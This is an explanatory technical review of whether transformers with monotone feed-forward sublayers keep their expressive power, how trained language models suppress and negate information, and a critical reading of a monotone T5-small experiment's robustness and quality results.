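The Boolean theorems are only a rough guide here. Neurons carry real numbers, and one subtraction of real numbers can do more than a single NOT gate can, as in arithmetic circuits, so counting NOT gates understates what attention can do. A transformer also has the same number of layers for every text, and constant-depth circuits can need many more NOT gates than Fischer's inverter. But attention doesn't need to keep the number of negations small, because it can negate every coordinate of every token at once in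 a single sublayer.

### Transformers as circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers can compute every function in TC⁰ if enough filler tokens follow the input. These tokens carry no information but give the model room for more parallel computation.

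*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this depends on the details of the model. Numerical precision matters most. If each number has a fixed number of bits, padded transformers match AC⁰, which has no threshold gates. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, they match TC⁰. The type of attention makes no difference, nor does the length of the vectors once they can distinguish all the positions in the text. Running the same layers repeatedly adds power in the same way as making a circuit deeper.

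All these circuits have NOT gates. Removing them can make a constant-depth circuit much larger. Cavalar and Oliveira cite a 2017 result about a monotone function that small constant-depth circuits with NOT gates can compute. Monotone circuits of depth d need roughly 2^(n^(1/d)) gates to compute it, even if they can use majority gates.

Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, apply an older theorem of this kind to education. In their example, concepts form a hierarchy whose levels alternate between requiring a student to master all of a concept's prerequisites and requiring any one of them. A circuit with t levels can evaluate such a hierarchy with a number of gates proportional to n, the number of basic concepts. For some hierarchies, a monotone threshold circuit with one level fewer needs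 exp(n^(Ω(1/t))) gates. General threshold circuits can evaluate them with far fewer levels. The theorem does not apply to ordinary transformers, which are not monotone, but it indicates what a fixed-depth transformer might lose if it were entirely monotone.

Ordinary transformers also struggled to learn a related monotone function, in which each concept needs a majority of its three prerequisites. With 27 basic concepts, a four-layer transformer was right on 79.7 percent of test cases, while a simple network that received only the share of concepts mastered, not which ones, was right on 80.0 percent. With 729 concepts, the figures were 68.4 and 68.3 percent. When training also rewarded correct intermediate results, the transformers became nearly perfect for 27 and 81 concepts. They had negative weights in every part of the network, so the obstacle was training, not a lack of reversals.

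### Attention in place of feed-forward layers

Attention can supply minus signs, and Huben and Morris prove that an attention head can also imitate a single feed-forward neuron. The neuron's activation must be SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x, or a rescaled SiLU, which can approximate ReLU as closely as desired.

The head has one internal dimension. Each token attends only to itself and to a bias token whose value is 0. If the neuron's weighted sum is x, the head gives the token itself a weight of sigmoid(x). It multiplies this weight by the value x, which gives SiLU(x). SiLU dips to about −0.28 before it rises, so the head can reproduce a neuron whose activation is not monotone.

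Replacing a feed-forward sublayer with attention takes one head per neuron. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads and would need 49,152 more. Changing signs takes far fewer, since one GPT-3 head can flip up to 128 directions at once. In a transformer with monotone feed-forward sublayers, it is therefore more efficient to use attention to change signs and the feed-forward neurons to provide nonlinearity.

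Two papers go further and remove the feed-forward sublayers altogether. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that two attention layers, with linear maps around them, can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded region. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that one attention layer with a single head is enough when it follows a linear layer.

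The single-head construction is a lookup table. It covers the space of possible inputs with a grid and stores the correct output for each grid point v. For an input z, the score of v is

⟨v, z⟩ − ½‖v‖²

where ⟨v, z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This score is highest for the grid point nearest to z. If a large factor multiplies the scores, nearly all the attention weight goes to that point, and the head returns its stored output.

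The grid covers every coordinate of every token, so ten tokens with four coordinates each and ten grid steps per coordinate need a table of 10⁴⁰ entries. If the actual inputs fall into a limited number of small regions, the number of parameters only has to grow in proportion to the number of regions. The linear layer must also mix tokens and add columns to hold the grid, which standard transformer layers do not do. Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not find the required weights. The theorems rule out a representational loss in models of this kind, but they are little help in estimating how large the models must be.

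### Why attention still needs residual connections

Attention without residual connections or feed-forward sublayers destroys information. Dong and colleagues proved that a stack of attention sublayers alone makes all tokens' vectors nearly identical. They call this rank collapse, because a table with identical rows has rank 1.

Averaging makes vectors more similar, and it does so faster as they get closer together. If the tokens differ by r, their attention weights differ on the order of r², and the outputs differ by that amount times r, or r³. With the constants in the bound set to 1, a difference of 0.5 shrinks to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The proof requires the weights to be small enough, but Dong and colleagues also saw collapse in experiments with larger weights.

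A residual connection lets each token's own vector bypass the averaging. Dong and colleagues show that a network with these connections can avoid collapse at any depth, but not that it always does. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) traces the outcome to the strength of the residual connections and the scale of the initial weights. *Force without transmission* (2026) reports that weakening the residual connection caused collapse in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters. With the connection intact, neither larger initial weights nor a gradual increase in weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, caused collapse.

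Cooper and colleagues keep the residual connections, so the collapse theorem does not apply to their model. The restriction may still weaken a second safeguard. According to *Transforming Rank* (2026), the second matrix of a feed-forward sublayer keeps the vectors from collapsing onto one shared direction. A non-negative matrix is poorly suited to this. For example, two vectors of 512 random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means that they point the same way. Multiplying both by a large random matrix with mixed signs leaves the similarity near 0.75, but a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1 raises it above 0.999. Attention can counteract this by subtracting the average of all tokens from each one, as in the first example of this section.

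Dong and colleagues found that feed-forward sublayers slow the collapse more when they respond more steeply to their inputs. But steeper responses also make a model more sensitive to small changes, which conflicts somewhat with the aim of robustness. Cooper and colleagues start training with the monotone part of each feed-forward sublayer close to zero, so at first the residual connections have to preserve the differences between tokens almost alone.

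### What remains of the guarantee

XOR is not monotone, so no model that computes it can be monotone from end to end. A model that subtracts internally can compute a monotone function such as matching and still be monotone as a whole. But its architecture no longer guarantees this, so someone would have to prove it for the trained weights, which can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

The guarantee that Cooper and colleagues do have covers one feed-forward sublayer at a time. The sublayer changes a token's vector h to

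F(h) = h + A†g(Ah)

The matrix A converts the vector into scores along the chosen directions, g is a monotone network, and A† converts the result back. If every score of h is at most the matching score of h′, the same is true after the sublayer.

This does not extend to the raw coordinates. If the only chosen direction is h₁ − h₂, the sublayer can raise that score by increasing h₁ and decreasing h₂ by equal amounts. A higher h₁ at the input can then lead to a lower h₂ at the output.

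The guarantee also does not extend from one layer to the next. Cooper and colleagues want a prompt that describes severe side effects to produce a stronger internal representation than one that merely mentions side effects. If the severe prompt enters a feed-forward sublayer with the higher scores, it keeps them. But earlier attention heads may have prevented it from having higher scores, and the next head may multiply severity by −2. A head can also write the negative of severity into another chosen direction, which makes the two prompts incomparable, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

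Normalization alone can have the same effect. The standard version subtracts the mean, so the entries of every normalized vector sum to 0 before any learned scaling and shifting. If two such vectors differ, the first is higher in some entries and lower in others. Requiring the feed-forward sublayer to be monotone in these raw entries therefore places no constraint on how its outputs for different vectors compare. For example, a neuron can compute −x₁ with non-negative weights, as x₂ + x₃ + … + x_d. Similarly, for slice functions, fixing the number of ones in the input lets a monotone circuit compute complements. T5 rescales its vectors without subtracting the mean, so this does not apply to it.

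Some of the benefits for verification remain within a single feed-forward sublayer. If we know the lowest and highest possible value of each score at the input, two evaluations give the exact range of each score at the output. Checking the whole model would also require carrying these ranges through attention and normalization, where they are likely to widen. Raising the chosen scores never lowers any of them within a feed-forward sublayer, so an auditor can look for the reversals elsewhere. This narrows the search only a little, since any ordinary attention head has weights of both signs.

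The broader guarantee that a stronger safety instruction can never make the response less safe no longer holds. Cooper and colleagues do not claim it, and state that they have no formal certificates of robustness.

A narrower guarantee is possible in principle. A designer could reserve one input coordinate for a safety signal and let it affect the output only through non-negative weights. Attention scores and normalization could not depend on that coordinate or on anything it influences. The model would then be monotone in the safety signal and unrestricted in everything else. But no context could reverse the signal's effect, even when the surrounding sentence negates it.

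## Which parts of trained language models suppress and reverse information

Attention can in principle supply the negation that monotone feed-forward sublayers lack. Cooper and colleagues argue that negation belongs in attention because attention links specific words and can therefore determine what a "not" or an "except" applies to, leaving the feed-forward sublayers only to refine the result. They also argue that feed-forward sublayers in ordinary models cancel features even when nothing in the text calls for it, which makes the models brittle. Restricting these sublayers should do little harm if they suppress little in trained models, but if they suppress a lot, a restricted model has to learn to suppress information in its other parts.

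Most of the evidence concerns logits, the scores a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. Each sublayer adds its output to a token's vector, and the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get the logits. Multiplying a single neuron's output weights by the same matrix therefore shows which tokens' scores the neuron raises and which it lowers. This shortcut, called the logit lens, ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output, so it works best near the end of the network.

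A monotone sublayer can lower a word's logit by a fixed amount, but it cannot lower it further as one of its inputs rises. It can still make the word less likely by raising the logits of other words, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising every other word's logit by 2 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering that word's logit by 2.

### Feed-forward neurons that demote words

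Early work suggested that feed-forward sublayers mostly promote words rather than suppress them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied a 24-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. On 2,000 text samples, they took the ten neurons with the largest output in each layer and measured how much each one changed the logit of a leading word. When a word rose to first place in GPT-2 and stayed there, these neurons raised its logit by 1.3 on average, and the strongest of them raised it by 8.5. When a word lost first place, they still raised its logit slightly, by 0.1 on average, so words mostly lost the lead because others overtook them.

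In the same data, neurons also often demoted words. Even when a word was on its way to first place, the most negative of the ten neurons lowered it by 4.9 on average. In the last two layers of GPT-2, some of the dominant neurons strongly demoted the leading word.

Geva and colleagues also reduced toxic output from GPT-2 using promotion alone. They picked ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, although the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

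*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) corrected the earlier account of late layers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues applied the logit lens to every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from different random weights. From about the middle of the network onward, neurons that raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens become increasingly common. At the very end, the balance shifts suddenly toward neurons that lower the scores of such a set, for example all tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

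These suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token is one they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and so keep the model from becoming overconfident. If so, more evidence for a parenthesis makes the neuron suppress parentheses more strongly, a response that a monotone sublayer rules out.

Other neurons lower confidence in a way that monotonicity would allow. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) held final-layer neurons at their average activation, one at a time, and measured how the output changed. In models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA2 7B, they found neurons that write in directions with almost no effect on the logits. Their output lengthens the vector, and the final normalization then shrinks the whole vector, including the parts that affect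 the logits. Suppose two words have logits of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 98 percent. If such a neuron doubles the vector's length, the logits become 2 and 0, and the probability drops to 88 percent.

In GPT-2 Small, capping one of these neurons at its average activation cut the output's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70 percent on repeated text. The neuron only adds to the vector, and normalization does the lowering, so a monotone sublayer could do the same if it is free to write in those directions.

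*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) is the broadest survey of newer models. It compares the input and output weights of every feed-forward neuron in 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. A neuron tends to strengthen what it responds to when the two sets of weights point the same way, and to weaken it when they point in opposite directions. Strengthening neurons dominate the early-middle layers of all 12 models, and the last few layers shift toward weakening. This fits the late shift in GPT-2 and Pythia, though the study relied mainly on weights and did not disable neurons to measure their effect.

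A neuron can weaken a quantity without reversing its order. If it subtracts half of x, the result is x − x/2 = x/2, which still rises with x. Cooper and colleagues' design excludes this neuron too, because the design requires non-negative weights in the part that the sublayer adds to its input. This is stricter than requiring the sublayer as a whole to be monotone.

### Attention heads that suppress repetition

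One of the best-understood suppressing parts of any language model is an attention head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it is already in the text. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used the head's weights to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary changes the logits. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

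*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identified weaker examples in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Each has an attention head that lowers the score of a repeated name. The paper reports that this suppression develops later in training than copying does. The search covered only attention heads, so it does not rule out a contribution from feed-forward neurons.

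In larger models, both attention and feed-forward sublayers suppress information. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, the feed-forward sublayers promoted all three answers, including any already given. In late layers, attention suppressed the answers already given, and the feed-forward sublayers suppressed them further. Yan and Jia traced the feed-forward suppression to attention by blocking attention from the last token to the earlier answers and measuring how the feed-forward outputs changed.

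A monotone sublayer could amplify suppression like this. If attention lowers the score for "Los Angeles", the sublayer can lower it further and still preserve order, since a lower input leads to a lower output. This is close to the division of labor that Cooper and colleagues have in mind.

### How models process "not"

The word "not" is a more direct test, and several 2026 studies trace its effect through a model. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) located sensitivity to negation in a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small. This weakly supports the assumption, because they tested only attention, and disabling the same heads had the opposite effect on an outside benchmark.

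Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They describe a sequence of steps:

- Early attention carries "not" to the position of the negated phrase.
- Attention in the middle layers delivers a representation of the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", for example, it raises "solid".
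- Later feed-forward sublayers raise specific answers, such as "metal".

In more than 80 percent of examples, the middle-layer attention raised at least one word related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. It visibly lowered words related to Y in just over 30 percent. Evidence for the feed-forward step is weaker, since Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 examples by hand and found interpretable promoting features in 8. It is also unclear where the model combines "not" with "gas", which Zhou and colleagues point out takes more than adding the two vectors. They sometimes describe middle-layer attention as building the combined representation and sometimes as moving it, so earlier feed-forward sublayers may do part of the building.

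Attention can also interfere with negation. Llama scored the right answer higher on only 50.5 percent of negated prompts, compared with 95.2 percent of the positive versions. When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in the later layers from bringing in information from other words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8 percent. Attention heads in those layers had been promoting words that commonly occur with the negated phrase, such as "frog" after "amphibian".

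Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, attribute a larger role to feed-forward neurons. They asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then the same questions with "not". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71 percent of cases. The rates were about 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

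Inside Gemma 3-12B, "not" made some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads attended more to "the capital of", which kept the answer a city. Feed-forward neurons then made a particular alternative, such as "Paris", more likely. Yoon and colleagues tested both parts on cases in which the model had wrongly repeated its answer despite "not". Removing what the selected heads carried over from words like "Spain" left 94.9 percent of the answers unchanged, while doubling the changes that "not" caused in the selected neurons left only 58.6 percent unchanged. The neurons clearly matter, but the two interventions differ in kind, so the figures do not rank attention and feed-forward sublayers exactly.

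Raising "Paris" whenever "not" appears is a monotone response, and it works for Spain. It fails for France:

| Country | "Not" in the question | Is "Paris" a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | no | no |
| Spain | yes | yes |
| France | no | yes |
| France | yes | no |

The last column is the XOR of "the country is France" and "the question contains *not*", so some part of the model must reverse something. In Gemma, weaker retrieval by attention provides a reversal, but often not a strong enough one. The model changed its answer 53.2 percent of the time when its top alternative differed from the original answer, but only 34.2 percent of the time when the two were the same. Yoon and colleagues found that the neurons tend to favor the same candidates regardless of the original answer.

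Both studies support part of the assumption, because attention carries the effect of "not" and feed-forward sublayers largely promote alternatives. But they do not show that the promoting neurons could work with non-negative weights. Yoon and colleagues ranked neurons by how much the change in their activation favored the new answer, so a neuron can rank highly by becoming less active when "not" appears.

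### Activations and gates

Requiring a sublayer to be monotone rules out negative weights as well as GELU and SiLU (also called Swish), two activation functions used in current models. Both dip below zero before they rise, and Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B that uses this dip. The neuron usually weakens the prediction "again". After a word like "once", where "again" is already a weak candidate, the activation falls into the dip. This flips the sign of the neuron's output, so the neuron strengthens "again". Replacing Swish with ReLU would remove this response.

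Many current models, including Llama and OLMo, also use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the same input:

activation = Swish(gate sum) × linear sum

The linear sum can be negative, so a single neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Non-negative weights do not make such a neuron monotone. For example, if the gate sum is 2 and the linear sum is −1, the activation is about −1.8. If an input that affects only the gate sum increases enough to raise that sum to 3, the activation falls to about −2.9.

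A gated neuron would be monotone if both factors were non-decreasing and never negative, for instance with non-negative weights and a ReLU on each sum, but it could then no longer switch between adding and subtracting. The T5-small model that Cooper and colleagues converted has ReLU neurons without gates, so they had neither the dip nor the gate to remove.

### What the location of a function leaves open

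A trained model may still perform a function after losing the part that normally performs it. McDougall and colleagues disabled three heads in GPT-2 Small that complete sentences like "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" by copying the right name, "Anna". Later heads made up for some of the loss without retraining. Copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation, because they now had less copying to suppress. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which began to copy the name.

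Training can also put similar functions in different places. Neurons whose output opposes their input occur mostly in the early layers of GPT-2 but in the late layers of the gated models that Gerstner and Schütze studied. The late suppression neurons may therefore have formed because they were easiest to learn when feed-forward weights could take either sign. Without that freedom, training might move the suppression to attention or normalization, or it might find no good substitute. Only retraining under the constraint can show which would happen.

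## Experiments on language models with monotone feed-forward layers

In February 2026, Cooper and colleagues replaced every feed-forward sublayer of a small language model with a monotone one and retrained the model. It became slightly worse at summarizing and much harder to disrupt by swapping words. The conversion changed more than the signs of the weights, so it is hard to say how much monotonicity contributed to either result. Nobody seems to have published a replication or follow-up as of early December 2026.

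### How Cooper and colleagues rebuilt T5-small

T5-small has six encoder layers, which read a text, and six decoder layers, which write the output. Each layer has a feed-forward sublayer with 2,048 hidden neurons. Together these sublayers contain about 24 million of the model's 60 million parameters.

In the new model, each feed-forward sublayer computes h + A†g(Ah), as described earlier. Training leaves the matrix A fixed and adjusts only g. Cooper and colleagues start g close to zero by setting every v in the weight formula log(1 + eᵛ) far below zero. For example, v = −6 gives a weight of about 0.0025.

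Training therefore starts from a T5-small whose feed-forward sublayers are effectively switched off. That is probably why the loss starts at 4.97, compared with 2.94 for an ordinary copy of the model. The loss falls to 3.05 within two epochs (passes through the training data), then improves slowly.

Both models were trained on about 150,000 examples of dialogue summaries, highlights and scientific abstracts. They used the same learning rate, but the monotone model had a longer warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. Cooper and colleagues planned to train with five random seeds but report results from only one. The table also includes the original T5-small without further training.

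| | Original | Fine-tuned | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss | – | 2.21 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail | 26.6 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| ROUGE-L on XSUM | 13.3 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Successful word-swap attacks | 69% | 63% | 19% |
| Average rise in loss under attack | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

### How much quality the model lost

ROUGE-L scores a summary by the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with a summary written by a person. Cooper and colleagues used 200 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, two collections of news articles with summaries. The monotone model scored about 3 percent lower than the fine-tuned copy on both. On CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuning itself lowered the score by 1.6 points, twice as much as the constraint did.

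Cooper and colleagues call the conversion "lossless" and point out that the confidence intervals overlap (22.7 to 25.6 for the monotone model and 23.6 to 26.4 for the fine-tuned one). The overlap is weak evidence that the models are equally good. Some articles are much easier to summarize than others, and that variation widens both intervals. Both models summarized the same articles, so comparing their scores article by article would remove most of that variation. Cooper and colleagues mention such paired tests in their appendix but report none for summary quality.

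The difference is clearer in the validation loss. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) defines perplexity as the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if 10 tokens were equally likely to come next. If Cooper and colleagues report the loss per token in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), as is usual, the fine-tuned model has a perplexity of 9.1 and the monotone one 12.7, which is 39 percent higher.

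A gap of 0.33 nats is large for a change to the feed-forward sublayers. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch with and without these sublayers. Removing all of them from a 20-layer model raised the loss by 0.47 nats. The data and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but a monotone T5-small may have lost a good part of what its feed-forward sublayers contributed.

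Summarization would hardly reveal such a loss, because most of what a summary needs is in the article. Ndubuaku and colleagues also compared an attention-only model with a standard model that had the same number of parameters but fewer layers. The attention-only model correctly answered 74 percent of science questions that came with a supporting passage, while the standard model correctly answered 66 percent. The standard model did better on tasks that required knowledge from training.

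Translation scores are also not very sensitive to the feed-forward sublayers. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) removed all of them from a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers, like T5-small, and trained it from scratch. Its BLEU score, another measure of overlap with human text, fell only from 35.6 to 33.5. Since removing the sublayers entirely lowers the score by only 6 percent, a 3 percent loss with monotone sublayers doesn't show that they are nearly as capable as ordinary ones.

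Average loss can also hide what a sublayer is needed for. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced single feed-forward sublayers with the best-fitting linear map. In GPT-2 Medium, the least damaging replacement raised perplexity by 1.6 percent, and replacing the last layer's sublayer raised it by 12.3 percent. Most of the computation was nearly linear, but a small share of cases depended on the nonlinearity, and the word alone didn't predict which. In Pythia-2.8B, by contrast, replacing the first layer's sublayer raised perplexity more than sixfold. Balogh's linear maps could have weights of either sign, so these figures don't measure the effect of requiring monotonicity. They do suggest that a model could lose a rarely needed ability with little change in its average loss.

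### What the attack measured

The word-swap attack replaces up to five words in each text, chosen using gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to small changes in each word's vector. It succeeded on 19 of 100 texts against the monotone model and on 63 against the fine-tuned one. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 13 to 28 percent and 53 to 72 percent, so chance in the choice of texts can't explain the difference. The paper's abstract reports the drop from 69 percent, but that is the rate for the original T5-small without fine-tuning.

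Cooper and colleagues define a successful attack in their methods section as one that lowers ROUGE-L by more than 10 percent, but in their results section as one that raises the loss by more than 10 percent. The numbers fit the second definition. The average rise in loss was 0.35 for the fine-tuned model and 0.14 for the monotone one, and the average relative rises were 16.2 and 5.2 percent. Dividing each model's average rise by its average relative rise gives about 2.2 and 2.7, close to the two models' validation losses.

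A "success" probably means that the reference summary became somewhat less likely, not that the model wrote a false or harmful summary. The definition also slightly favors the monotone model, whose loss starts higher, so that a 10 percent rise is about 0.25 for it and 0.22 for the other model. This explains little of the gap, because the absolute rises differ by more than a factor of two.

Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two more random seeds and got identical results. This is unsurprising, because they reused the same trained models and the attack as described involves no random choices. Another training run might produce a more or less robust model.

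A second attack searched for a short phrase that disrupts the model when placed before any text. It raised the loss by 0.73 percent for the monotone model, 0.89 percent for the fine-tuned one and 0.97 percent for the original. Cooper and colleagues consider these effects too small to support strong conclusions.

Cooper and colleagues also claim better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They report no jailbreak test, and a T5-small trained to summarize has no safety training. They acknowledge that they tested only T5-small, and they leave larger models and a wider range of tasks to future work.

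### What changed besides the signs

The conversion threw away the trained feed-forward weights, while the fine-tuned copy kept them. It may also have made the sublayers much narrower. Cooper and colleagues don't report how many directions they used or how many neurons g has. If g took 16 scores and had 2,048 hidden neurons, it would have about 65,000 weights, compared with 2.1 million in the sublayer it replaces, and could change a token's vector in only 16 of 512 dimensions. A model with such limited feed-forward sublayers might be harder to disrupt regardless of the signs of their weights.

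Restricting weights to be non-negative doesn't by itself make a sublayer less sensitive. Since g never decreases, a rise of 1 in a score always becomes a rise of at least 1. The design excludes the neurons described earlier that weaken a quantity by subtracting part of it, so the robustness must come from something else, such as a small g or changes that training made elsewhere in the model.

Three control models would help to separate these explanations:

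- **Free signs.** This model has the same new sublayers, the same width and the same near-zero start, but its weights can become negative. Comparing it with the monotone model would isolate the effect of the signs.
- **No feed-forward sublayers.** If this model summarizes as well as the monotone one and resists attack equally well, the monotone sublayers contribute little.
- **Equal loss.** This is an ordinary T5-small whose training stops when its validation loss reaches 2.54. It would show whether a model that fits the data less closely is also less sensitive to word swaps.

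A fair comparison would need several training runs and a separately tuned learning rate for each model. Using the same optimizer as Cooper and colleagues, Ndubuaku and colleagues found that the best learning rate for a standard transformer was four times the best rate for an attention-only one. Tuning lowered the standard model's loss from 2.254 to 2.199, an improvement nearly as large as the remaining difference of 0.068 between the two kinds of model. They also trained two theoretically equivalent models to measure how much results vary when there is no real difference between models, and found a difference of 0.0015. Cooper and colleagues used one learning rate for both of their models, so better tuning might shrink their gap of 0.33 nats. If it does, their result overstates how much monotonicity raises the loss.

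### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defense defeats a gradient-based attack without removing the weakness the attack targets. Suppose one word swap would raise the loss by 0.5. In an ordinary model, the gradient might predict a rise of 0.4, so the attack selects that swap. In another model, the outputs of the neurons involved have leveled off near the current text, and the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.01. The attack then selects a less damaging swap, although the first would still raise the loss by 0.5.

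Gradient masking has misled researchers before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Attacks designed to account for the masking could get around those seven. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that a defense makes random, and gradients that explode or vanish.

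Cooper and colleagues propose that their model is robust because of something close to vanishing gradients. Some activations level off for large inputs, and a neuron in the flat part passes on almost no gradient. With non-negative weights, a further rise in the scores can only push the neuron further into the flat part, so it stays there. They describe this as a local effect that weakens gradients without eliminating them, and they say it doesn't prevent all attacks.

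It isn't clear that the argument applies to their model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the original T5 uses ReLU, which is flat only below zero, and rising scores move a neuron out of that region. Cooper and colleagues don't say which activation g uses. If it levels off, the conversion changed the activation as well as the signs, and the training difficulty that Sartor and colleagues described for such activations could account for part of the higher loss.

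To find out, an evaluator could use attacks that don't depend on the model's gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the success of such attacks where gradient-based ones fail as a warning sign. The evaluator could measure the effect of each candidate swap directly, or take swaps that work on the fine-tuned copy and apply them to the monotone model. For short texts, the evaluator could even try every single-word swap. A text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of about 32,000 give 1.6 million versions, which is manageable for a model this small. The worst of them would show how vulnerable the model is to one swap.

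Cooper and colleagues' search for a disruptive phrase seems to try candidates directly, but it barely affected any of the three models, so it can't reveal masking in one of them. They also describe testing whether phrases found for one model work on another, but give no results. Passing a standard checklist wouldn't rule out masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five usual symptoms don't cover every case.

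### An experiment that isolates the sign

*Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of control that the T5 study lacks, though in a different part of a model. A Backpack language model gives each word several fixed vectors, which often correspond to different senses, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. In the original design the weights can't be negative, so the model can ignore the river sense of "bank" but can't use it to make words about rivers less likely. When Skianis and colleagues allowed negative weights, the river sense received a weight of −0.50 in a financial context.

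Over three training runs of each version, negative weights lowered perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52. The version with negative weights computes two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other, so the extra set might have helped by itself. When Skianis and colleagues added the two sets instead, perplexity was 24.30. Negative weights therefore account for roughly three quarters of the gain. The advantage shrank from 4.4 percent in a model with 70 million parameters to 2.5 percent in one with 350 million.

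In an ordinary transformer, a similar change to the attention weights made almost no difference (21.00 compared with 21.09), since attention can already subtract through its other matrices. Skianis and colleagues argue that the restriction matters in a Backpack because nothing after the weighted sum can make up for it. A monotone feed-forward sublayer has unrestricted attention before and after it, so the rest of the network is better able to compensate.

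They also took a trained model that used negative weights and set those weights to zero, which raised its perplexity from 23.5 to 350. The perplexity of a model that never had negative weights was only about one point higher than that of the intact model. Existing language models may therefore depend on their suppressing neurons, while a model trained without them from the start may perform almost as well. Cooper and colleagues began with attention layers that had been trained alongside ordinary feed-forward sublayers, so a model trained from scratch under the constraint might do better than theirs.

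In *Semi-Nonnegative GPT*, Li, Liu and colleagues imposed non-negative constraints during pretraining to make the model's representations easier to interpret. The abstract reports strong performance on downstream tasks but gives no figures.

### Feed-forward units with explicit negation

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, added negation to the feed-forward sublayer instead of restricting it. Each of Oskin's units computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, which measure how strongly two features are present. It outputs two products:

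- A × B, meaning "A and B"
- A × (1 − B), meaning "A and not B"

Oskin trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which these units made up a quarter of each feed-forward sublayer and ordinary GELU neurons made up the rest. After two epochs its perplexity was 18.36, compared with 18.32 for a standard model of the same size. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, Oskin's model got 79.0 percent right and the standard model got 82.3 percent.

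Some of its largest losses involved words like "ever", which usually need a negative word or a question earlier in the sentence. "Nobody has ever left" is grammatical, but "Somebody has ever left" is not. Explicit negation inside the sublayer did not help, because it applies to one token at a time and the relevant word comes earlier. Oskin then added units that track whether a feature occurred in the last few tokens, which raised the score to 81.0 percent.

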